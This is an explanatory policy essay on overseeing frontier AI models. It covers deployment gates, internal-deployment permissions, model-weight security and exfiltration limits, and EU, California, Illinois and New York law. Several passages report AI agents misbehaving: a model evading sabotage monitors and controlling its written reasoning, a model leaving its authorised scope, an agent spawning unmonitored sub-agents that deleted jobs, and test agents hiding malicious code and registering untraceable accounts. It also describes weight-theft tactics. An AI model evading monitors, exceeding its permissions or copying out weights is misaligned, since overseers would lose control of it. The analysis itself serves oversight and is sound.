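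OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and filters outside the model should catch some of them, so the real chance could be much lower. An outsider would have to attack the complete system to measure it.

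OpenAI also revised its system card on 9 September, six days after the release began. The revision added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. An overseer would have found this warning more useful before the release.

### Mythos, Fable and the later Astras

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In June it released one model under two names, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, with different safeguards. By September, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all limiting their most capable cyber configurations to vetted users. Anthropic's programme for these users is called Glasswing.

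A verifier can cover both products with a single capability test with safeguards off, and the two names make it easier for readers to see which safeguards still need a separate test. Readers have to look more carefully with Astra. OpenAI noted beside some of its September cyber results that they reflected Daybreak Blue access, which most customers don't have.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A voluntary pre-release check therefore held back a commercially valuable model, but outsiders don't know what score the model needed to pass.

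GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical abilities. It was the first model rated High for self-improvement that OpenAI had released externally, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that rating earlier.

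Outside testing improved GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, tested without its external biology filters, that rarely refused to help evade the checks on DNA orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would have had some protection without this fix, but with one less layer. SecureBio had access from 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, a far better timetable than the four days it got with the first Astra.

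### Why internal deployment needs its own permission

A test before public release comes too late for a model already in use inside the company. The July attack on Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI evaluation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack only a week later, and that an unreleased model, which the company has never named and has since deactivated, played a key part.

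*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. The paper argues that the most advanced systems will be deployed internally first, and that some may never be released. The most valuable use of such a system may be to automate AI research, because AI researchers are scarce and expensive. A company that does this can build better models sooner, use each one to build the next, and pull further ahead of its competitors. It then has less reason to sell access to its best model, because doing so would also help rivals.

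Stix and colleagues are most concerned about two dangers. The first is that a model secretly pursuing its own goals helps build its successors and gains access to more of the company's systems. The second is that the company itself, out of public view, accumulates enough power to threaten democratic institutions. Both are forecasts, and the researchers acknowledge how little outsiders know about internal use. But the Hugging Face attack shows that their main point about timing doesn't depend on either forecast.

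They recommend tests for scheming before internal use, rules on which employees may use a model and for what, two internal oversight bodies, reports to selected government agencies, and joint emergency plans. Governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent when they wrote. OpenAI has since adopted some similar measures, though it runs the checks itself. For Astra, it introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use, and an initial period of restricted use before more staff could use Astra as a coding agent.

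Other developers have promised less. In METR's December 2025 survey, nine of the twelve published safety policies contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had only deployment conditions, which may do little to constrain a model that the company never plans to release.

The best objection to a strict internal gate is that developers learn from using their models. OpenAI based Astra's public monitoring system on the one it had used internally. A ban on all internal use until every test was complete would postpone such lessons until customers were involved. A limited first permission avoids most of this problem, and it could require the following:

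- **A starting point.** The permission comes before the model first uses tools outside a sealed environment. "Before deployment" is too vague, because testing a model already involves using it.
- **Named uses.** Staff may ask the model to write code, for example, but not to change the monitoring system or train its successor. Each new use needs a new permission.
- **Limited access.** The model gets only the passwords, network connections and computing power that the task requires. It can't read its own weights.
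- **A tested alarm.** The verifier plants sabotage tasks and measures how often a human receives an alert in time to stop them.
- **An outside record.** A government institute learns which version is in use, at what capability level and with which exceptions, before staff start using it.
- **A short life.** The permission expires after a few weeks or when the developer trains the model further.

The verifier should take particular care to test the alarm that the company's staff actually respond to. OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage in a copy of the company's systems and hide it from the monitors. Astra almost never evaded a highly sensitive monitor that saw both its actions and its written reasoning. But it had some success against the production system, which didn't always give the sabotage a high enough priority to alert the security team. A company may not use the more sensitive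 monitor every day because it also raises many false alarms.

Astra did this because OpenAI instructed it to, and the company found no sign that it could conceal complicated reasoning. Still, it could control its written reasoning much better than earlier models. When asked to follow a rule about how it wrote that reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, it complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring that worked for one model may not work for the next, which is a strong argument for permitting deployment only for short periods.

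### Voluntary gates or a licence

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that private companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. Food and drug manufacturers can't be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and exempting AI developers from that principle looks harder to justify as people use AI for more critical work. Newman and colleagues want independent bodies to help set the thresholds as well as test against them, with a safety margin for uncertainty. Under a licence, a public body would also have to agree before the developer moved to the next stage.

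Voluntary gates are faster than gates run by a public body. OpenAI made a public announcement and began a partial pause within about a day of reaching its conclusion about Astra, and few public bodies could act that quickly. Speed matters mainly when the decision is to stop. A licensing law could require the developer to stop immediately on its own evidence and to get the public body's agreement only before continuing.

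Developers also have more expertise, though public bodies can acquire a good deal of it. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian's coverage, describes a simulated company network that specialists at UK AISI spent five months building. With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra obtained an encrypted form of the administrator's password in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168. The first Astra also succeeded every time, but more slowly. AISI had expected the defences to last months. A public body can evidently build a serious test, but it may misjudge how long the test will stay difficult.

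Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is a risk in a small field where officials and developers recruit the same people. A licensing body would probably also depend on developers for data. Voluntary gates have the same problem, because the company seeking permission also grants it.

Anthropic's reason for not committing to the full precautions by itself is competitive pressure. That pressure is also the strongest argument for a licence, because a licence would impose the same delay on every developer in a country, though not on foreign ones.

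A voluntary gate with outside checks is probably enough for selected testers and vetted customers, since the developer can act quickly and close accounts. A licence seems better justified for the general release of a model at Critical, and most of all for open weights. It is harder to decide which should apply to internal use, but a reasonable compromise might be to let a limited permission take effect unless the public body objects within a few days.

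### Delayed defenders and protected incumbents

Restrictions on deployment can hurt the people they are meant to protect. OpenAI admits that Astra's extra checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AISI's simulated network was probably better protected than many real companies, so those companies urgently need better defences.

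Supporters of staged deployment reply that defenders in the vetted group get the strongest tools before attackers do. During OpenAI's tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws, which the company reported to the software's maintainers. This head start is useful only if the group includes the right defenders. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need access more than a large bank does, but is less likely to be an important customer. The entry rules should favour people who can fix software that many others depend on. The delay before wider release should also be short, since attackers may soon get similar abilities from another model.

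Gates may also favour incumbents, because a large company can afford months of tests and a start-up may not. Thresholds based on capability reduce this problem, since a small company with a weaker model wouldn't need the expensive tests. A pooled fund could pay for tests at small companies whose models do need them.

A developer that runs a vetted programme can choose who gets the best tools, and might refuse a competitor. Written entry rules, reasons for each refusal and a way to appeal to an outside body would help. A developer could also keep its strongest model for its own researchers while the public waits, which would widen the lead that Stix and colleagues worry about. That is a good reason to put conditions on internal use as well.

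### Signs that a gate has failed

A threshold that changes after the result is known deserves suspicion, even when the new wording is better. The clearest example so far is xAI's removal of thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded. Developers need to correct bad definitions, so the fairest rule would be to let them do so but require them to publish the model's result under both wordings.

Shortened testing is easy to detect if the developer publishes when each verifier got access and when it reported. An overseer should also watch for results that arrive after the decision they could have informed. UNIAN's report on AISI's network test appeared about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's public release. It probably wouldn't have changed the model's rating, which was already Critical, but might have affected the choice of safeguards.

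Exceptions are harder to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes a "small group of testers", but without a number, outsiders can't tell when the group is no longer small. A developer could publish how many organisations have access each month, how many it refused, and how many internal projects are allowed to skip a safeguard.

A gate can also fail because nobody specified its threshold. In September OpenAI promised not to accept further loss of its ability to monitor models "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that they were aligned, but it didn't state the limit. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, according to OpenAI's own summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI released the model, and outsiders can't tell whether it was within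 the limit.

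## Limiting copies of a model and its use off site

An overseer's limits on deploying a model bind only the developer. Anyone else who has the weights can train away the model's refusals and run it without filters, whatever stage of release the overseer approved. METR notes that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure.

Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than building one. RAND's (2024) study of how to protect weights cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Besides the weights, a thief would need only chips and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

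### Stored copies, running instances and sites

A limit on "copies" could apply to stored copies, running instances or sites. A stored copy is any file containing the weights, including backups and versions saved during training. A running instance is the model working on a task, for example as one AI agent. Many instances can share one set of weights loaded onto a group of chips. A site is a place where somebody stores or runs the weights.

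| Limit on | Main purpose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copies | Preventing theft, because there are fewer files to guard | A thief needs only one |
| Running instances | Keeping control, because staff can watch fewer agents more closely | A permitted instance can still do harm |
| Sites | Preventing theft and use beyond the permission, because fewer operators have access | An approved operator can break the rules |

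*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the security blogger Constantin on the company's report, describes how contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model. The key gave access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody took the weights, as Constantin points out, so this was unauthorized use, which a limit on stored copies wouldn't have prevented.

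In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Following old instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks switched off. None of these agents was monitored, and Anthropic discovered them only because one deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. A limit on the number of running instances might have stopped the extra agents from starting.

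### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study defines five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. It covers 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The last column of the table is approximate because most developers describe their defences in their own terms.

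| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Where developers stand |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Google recommends it for its first thresholds on weapons and cyberattacks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | The closest match to what Anthropic and xAI claim, though Anthropic excludes many insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers | Google recommends that the whole industry adopt it for models that automate AI research |
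| SL5 | Those hackers' top-priority operations | An industry task force hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 |

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it protected its strongest models against most non-state attackers. It excluded state programmes that target it specifically and "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This definition could include many ordinary employees. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could stop the most capable state attackers.

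According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic still names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR surveyed in December 2025 listed security practices for models at High but didn't name a RAND level.

The highest security level is far beyond ordinary corporate security. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) imagine an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts, lasting years and costing up to $1 billion. They wrote the draft for a task force that includes security staff from frontier developers. The draft starts with the buildings and chips that take years to prepare, so the target date is 2028 or 2029.

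### How to limit copies and sites

The simplest tool is a register that would record, for each stored copy, a fingerprint of the weights, the site, the person responsible, and the dates of creation and deletion. Some developers may find it hard to list every copy. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

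An overseer could then cap the number of sites. The draft SL5 standard would keep protected weights inside isolated networks called weight enclaves, each in a single facility, with no direct network connection between them. It allows several enclaves, so the overseer would have to set the limit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. This would also make it easier to account for every running instance.

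Most large developers rely on other companies' machines. Anthropic's main models run on cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as through its own service. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no more secure than the hosting companies' computers. The post also accuses Anthropic of probably breaking an earlier promise to withstand corporate spies at those companies. Outsiders can't confirm or refute that accusation, but the general argument is sound, so an overseer who checked only the developer's own offices would miss much of the risk.

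A permission for off-site deployment should require the host to run only the approved version, make no further copies, report incidents within a fixed time and let the verifier inspect. Somebody should also test the host's setup before the model runs there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models with their cyber safeguards off broke into real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured.

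Installations that a customer controls need even stricter terms, because the developer may not be able to see what happens there. Anthropic supplies a version of Claude for national security work that refuses fewer requests and runs on Amazon's secret and top secret clouds. Its users must have security clearances, and in February 2026 Anthropic said that it didn't monitor how they used the model. The work may well be too secret for the company to see, but a government inspector with clearance could check that the model was used only as permitted.

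Encrypting a model's weights gives the developer more control over copies on other people's machines. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes weights that anyone can copy but that are useless without authorised hardware. The machine decrypts them only inside a secure enclave, after attestation shows that it is running approved software. Another version ties the weights to the physical quirks of one chip, and the most extreme version builds them permanently into the silicon.

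Encryption also helps when a customer's permission to use a model ends. The customer can't easily prove that it has deleted every copy of the weights, but if the copies are encrypted and the developer controls the key, the developer can stop releasing it. This fails if somebody has already stolen the key or saved the decrypted weights.

Current chips don't fully support such limits. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host computer's processor for protection, and that commercial chips generally aren't secured against physical attacks. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. Protecting weights and other components with secure enclaves came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module to hold the weights came eighth. Some of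 the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and could profit from several of the paper's recommendations.

Location checks can help show whether approved chips have moved. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 5 milliseconds after the message was sent must have come from within 500 kilometres. The chip can delay its reply to seem farther away, but it can't make the signal travel faster. Several servers can narrow the area without revealing an address.

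Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracts a chip's private key could fake the chip's location. The method also locates only the chip, and someone could copy the weights to a machine that doesn't take part in any checks.

### A terabyte through a narrow connection

Frontier models are big files, so limiting the speed of outgoing data can slow a thief down. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte. If the connection out of the building can carry only 1 megabyte a second, a full copy takes about 12 days. At 100 kilobytes a second, it takes about 116 days.

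*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that a thief can steal a model faster by compressing it first, though it still recommends strict limits on outgoing data. The table assumes compression to a quarter of the original size, purely as an illustration. A thief who has broken into several sites, each with its own limit, could also save time by taking a different part of the file from each.

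| Outgoing limit at each site | Full copy from one site | Compressed copy from one site | Full copy from ten sites at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 3 days | 28 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 29 days | 12 days |

The last column is a good reason to combine a limit on outgoing data with a cap on sites.

A slow connection gives the developer time to notice a theft and cut it off, even if the intruder has defeated the other defences. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025. It expected eventually to lower the rate enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. The draft SL5 standard calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it would slow attempts at theft even if nobody detected them. But the delay helps only if someone eventually responds. If an alarm took a week to sound, an intruder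 could copy out about 600 gigabytes at 1 megabyte a second.

The limit also slows legitimate traffic. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 megabyte a second carries about 250,000 tokens a second, enough for 5,000 people to receive 50 tokens a second each. That might suit an unreleased model that only staff use, but a public service with millions of users would need a much faster connection. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's raw reasoning before an answer leaves the protected network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every outgoing message to an incoming request, so the server can't start sending data by itself.

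Limiting how fast data can leave a site can't protect valuable secrets that are very small. A 32-byte encryption key would leave in less than a thousandth of a second, and a thief who already had the encrypted weights might need nothing else. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) concludes that software that checks a model's answers for hidden data can slow bulk theft but can't prevent the theft of small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says that a person can pass on some of the most important research ideas in a short conversation.

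A rival can also train an imitation on the model's answers without needing its weights. Anthropic considers about 10,000 transcripts enough for such an attack to succeed, provided they make the imitation better at high-risk tasks. At 20 kilobytes each, the transcripts would take under four minutes to send over the faster connection.

### Models that might copy themselves

An AI agent could in principle try to take its own weights. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on skills they would need to replicate themselves, and their success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute cautions that these were controlled tests. A real attempt would have to succeed at every stage while people tried to stop it, so the results don't show that a model could spread in real conditions.

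An accident during the institute's own tests in July 2026 gives some newer evidence about related skills. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with their normal safeguards off and internet access deliberately allowed. In ten runs, agents took action against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It registered accounts through an anonymity network, hid the code in a genuine fix, and used a second account to make it look as though someone had approved the change.

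No agent copied itself. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, so the result may be weak evidence about other models. But an escaped model would need accounts that nobody could trace to it, and an agent obtained some without being told to.

A limit on outgoing data slows a model trying to send out its own weights as much as it slows a human thief. It does not stop a model from starting extra instances on the developer's own machines, where the weights are already loaded. METR found earlier in 2026 that agents could plausibly start small groups of unauthorised instances this way. To catch them, the developer has to compare the running agents with the authorised ones.

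### Confirming the limits without publishing a map

A list of the sites and their defences would be extremely useful to a thief. A verifier can check the limits without publishing one:

1. The developer gives each site a code and writes a register entry for every stored copy.
2. It commits to the entries by giving the verifier only their hashes, and can include blank entries to hide the total.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, and the developer reveals only those. Inspectors learn the address shortly before they visit.
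4. At the site, they compare the weights with the registered fingerprint and look for copies that aren't in the register.
5. They read the machine's log, which records each time it decrypted the weights. A chip signs every entry, and each entry contains a hash of the one before, so a missing line would show.
6. They try to send out a large file of random data, to see whether the limit holds and whether anyone responds.
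7. The verifier publishes a yes-or-no finding, such as "every copy we checked was at an approved site, and the outgoing limit worked", along with the share of sites visited.

The share of sites inspected matters because a few visits can easily miss a problem. Suppose a developer has 50 sites and is breaking the rules at five of them. If inspectors visit ten sites at random, they have about a 69% chance of visiting at least one of the five. If the developer is breaking the rules at only one site, the chance of visiting it is 20%. Four rounds of visits, each with a new random selection of ten sites, would raise that chance to 59% if the violation lasted throughout.

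Random visits also can't find a site that the developer never registered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for undeclared activity as a separate problem and describes six ways of checking how people use AI chips. Protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff could begin with relatively little preparation. Methods that rely on features inside the chips, or on devices attached to them, need much more research before they could withstand a determined cheat. All six are designed to oversee thousands of chips running for months, so they might miss a single hidden copy.

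Confidential checks already have a partial precedent. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them and kept the details of the system's weaknesses out of its public August report.

That report also lists ten controls that protect the weights, including limits on outgoing data. It withholds caveats about six of them and doesn't identify which six. The secrecy is reasonable, but readers can't tell whether the caveats are trivial or make a control useless. A verifier with the full text could tell readers, without revealing the caveats, whether any of them undermine the limits on outgoing data.

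### A delay of about four months

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If anyone can soon download a model with the same dangerous abilities, strict limits on the original provide only a short delay. A thief restricted to 100 kilobytes a second would need nearly four months to steal an uncompressed copy of the trillion-parameter model, by which time a comparable model might be free to download. On that estimate, slowing the connection much further would gain little.

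But Epoch's estimate is an average, and the gap may be wider for some dangerous abilities. The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed AISI's mock corporate attack about four months after Mythos Preview, but it exploited none of the Chrome flaws on which the strongest models often succeeded. Even a four-month delay can help if defenders use it to fix the flaws that a new model finds. It would help less against biological weapons, because defenders can't patch people's vulnerability to a pathogen as they would a software flaw.

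An overseer should still drop the limits on a model once an equally dangerous one is public. RAND makes the same point about a model whose own weights are public, because guarding particular copies of it then achieves nothing.

Until then, the limits hinder useful work. A hospital may have to keep patient records on its own computers, so a cap on sites could leave it without a model that would help its doctors. The limits may hinder researchers more. Thiergart and colleagues admit that their rule against connecting weight enclaves could make it infeasible to train one model across distant data centres, because developers would have to move large files between the centres on encrypted disks.

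A partial solution is to apply the limits only to models above a capability threshold, and to apply the strictest ones before release, when few people need access. The hospital could still run a less capable model without restriction. To use a restricted model, the hospital could run encrypted weights on approved chips, which could let it keep its records in the building without ever holding a readable copy of the model.

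The register creates another risk, because a thief who obtained it would know where to look. Thieves may also have more reason to steal a model as developers close off easier ways to misuse it, a trend that Anthropic expects. The developer can reduce the danger by keeping site codes and addresses in separate places, under different people's control, and by leaving any description of the defences out of the register. The developer still needs a register, because without one it would have no reliable way to tell an authorised copy from one made by an intruder or an AI agent.

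## What the law requires

Nearly every outside check described so far happened because a developer agreed to it. Several new laws make parts of this work compulsory, but most of them require only that a developer follow its own safety policy, not that an outsider find out what a model can do.

A compliance audit can reach a different conclusion from a test of the capability itself. In a hypothetical case, a developer's policy requires staff to put 200 biology questions to each new model and to treat any score under 60% as below the capability threshold. The latest model scores 52%. A compliance auditor who confirms that staff asked the questions, recorded the score correctly and applied the right precautions can honestly report no violations. A verifier who tests the capability itself might train the model further, see it score 75%, and conclude that it has crossed the threshold.

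### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The supplier must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require the supplier to involve an outside party in any of this.

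The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes much closer. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories define tiers of risk by what a model can do, so the tiers are capability thresholds. They also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless it is similarly safe to or safer than a model already assessed, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any.

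The first exception is reasonable, since a model weaker than its predecessors rarely needs a new outside test. The second could become a loophole, because few groups can test for biological risks and they may all decline if a company offers them four days and a restrictive contract. The Commission would then have to judge whether the company's search for testers was genuine.

By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report, redacted only where national security law requires it. The signatory must publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken the company's safeguards.

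### What the Commission can demand to see

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. After consulting on a draft of the detailed rules earlier in the year, it adopted them on 20 July, and they entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* lists the kinds of access in the draft, all of which remain in the final text.

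*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets the European Commission demand a model's source code and weights, use of the model through an online interface, and access to the machines that host it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", which Transluce did not get at OpenAI.

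The regulation also deals with several practical problems that voluntary evaluators have met:

- The Commission sets the deadline for access and can specify how fast the model must respond. The company may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.
- It can require the company to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity. This helps protect private test questions, although the Commission would still have to confirm that the logging was off.
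- Experts must keep secrets and maintain adequate security throughout their appointment.
- The company can object to an expert, but only the Commission can end the appointment.

When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts over at least the previous 12 months with AI companies, including those not under evaluation. Most experienced evaluators have recently signed a contract with a developer, even if only a confidentiality agreement, so a strict reading would exclude many of the best candidates. But the Commission only has to consider these contracts, so it can still appoint people who have them.

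The Commission may evaluate a model but doesn't have to, so a model could cross a threshold without any official testing it. In an emergency the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but it needs initial evidence that the company has infringed the Act, and a high score on a biology test isn't an infringement. After a full evaluation, however, serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk is enough for the Commission to request mitigation, and it can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

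Internal deployment may be a larger gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company could argue that this exempts a model only its own researchers use.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the trade news site PPC Land. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A company that refuses the Commission access for an evaluation can also face a fine.

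### California's disclosure law

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, approved on 29 September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess capability thresholds and how they use third parties.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it can meet this requirement without involving any.

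SB 53 also covers models that never reach the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The state therefore learns only what the developer's own assessment found about internal use, and no outsider has to check it.

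The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who check AI systems. The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to determine by January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations". The text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines these as auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and choosing the methods to do so. That is close to the expertise needed to verify a capability threshold.

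SB 813 does not expressly require developers to hire a designated organisation. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A developer may still have a reason to use it. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit that met the recognised standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A designated organisation may charge the developer market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

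The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more directly. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The public can report misconduct, and a violation can lead to removal from the register and a referral to the Attorney General.

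SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls needed to comply with state law, so a group that only measures whether a model can help a novice make a weapon isn't conducting one. The compulsory register would therefore cover compliance auditors but not capability testers, who would have only the voluntary scheme.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers models and companies of the same size as California's SB 53 does and imposes many of the same duties. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, required from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind in the United States.

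The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether a joint business group like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would count.

The auditor must receive all the materials it reasonably needs, including full versions of everything the developer published with redactions. In return, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid notes and copies. The auditor's report then covers:

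- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements for its framework and disclosures
- any material departures from those requirements, with reasons and recommendations
- the developer's internal controls and the senior staff responsible for them
- the auditor's methods, the kinds of information it reviewed, and any conflicts of interest

Nothing on this list requires the auditor to run a model or to judge whether the developer's tests were hard enough.

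The law could indirectly make a capability check compulsory, because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a framework promises that an outside group will test every model near a threshold, the developer must keep that promise or risk a penalty. But the developer can remove the promise if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

The annual schedule also limits the audit. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. An annual audit could find that the developer had skipped a required test, but probably only after the developer had replaced the model.

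Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's mistaken account of its bioweapon filters might well fall under that exception.

Illinois protects certain employees who report dangers or violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers must also set up an anonymous reporting process and send monthly updates to the employee who reported. The main protection covers reports to state and federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to outside auditors or evaluators. An employee who told a verifier about missing transcripts might therefore have less protection than one who told the Attorney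 General, which is a serious omission given the dismissals at OpenAI.

### New York's RAISE Act

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The maximum penalties are the same as in Illinois.

The law doesn't require an independent audit, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out in its comparison of the three states. It also doesn't protect whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It adds little to California's law for someone who wants to know whether a model has crossed a threshold.

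### Who can challenge a redaction

California and Illinois use nearly identical redaction clauses. In Illinois, a developer may make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

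These grounds cover most of the sensitive details a threshold check produces, and the duty to describe each redaction is useful. But the developer decides which redactions are necessary, and neither law gives the public a way to appeal. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, and the law expressly rules out private suits for one. New York's law also expressly rules them out, according to Wilson Sonsini. California's law reserves civil penalties to the Attorney General too, but it doesn't expressly rule out private suits, and it lets covered employees sue over retaliation.

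The Attorney General of Illinois may also have trouble spotting an unjustified redaction, because the developer must give officials the redacted audit report but has no general duty to give them the unredacted one. Legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain an unredacted report, since a separate clause exempts any they hold from public records requests.

The auditor is in a better position to object because it sees the full documents and audits compliance with the redaction rule. It could report that the developer had removed something without good reason, but the developer may also redact the auditor's report before publishing it.

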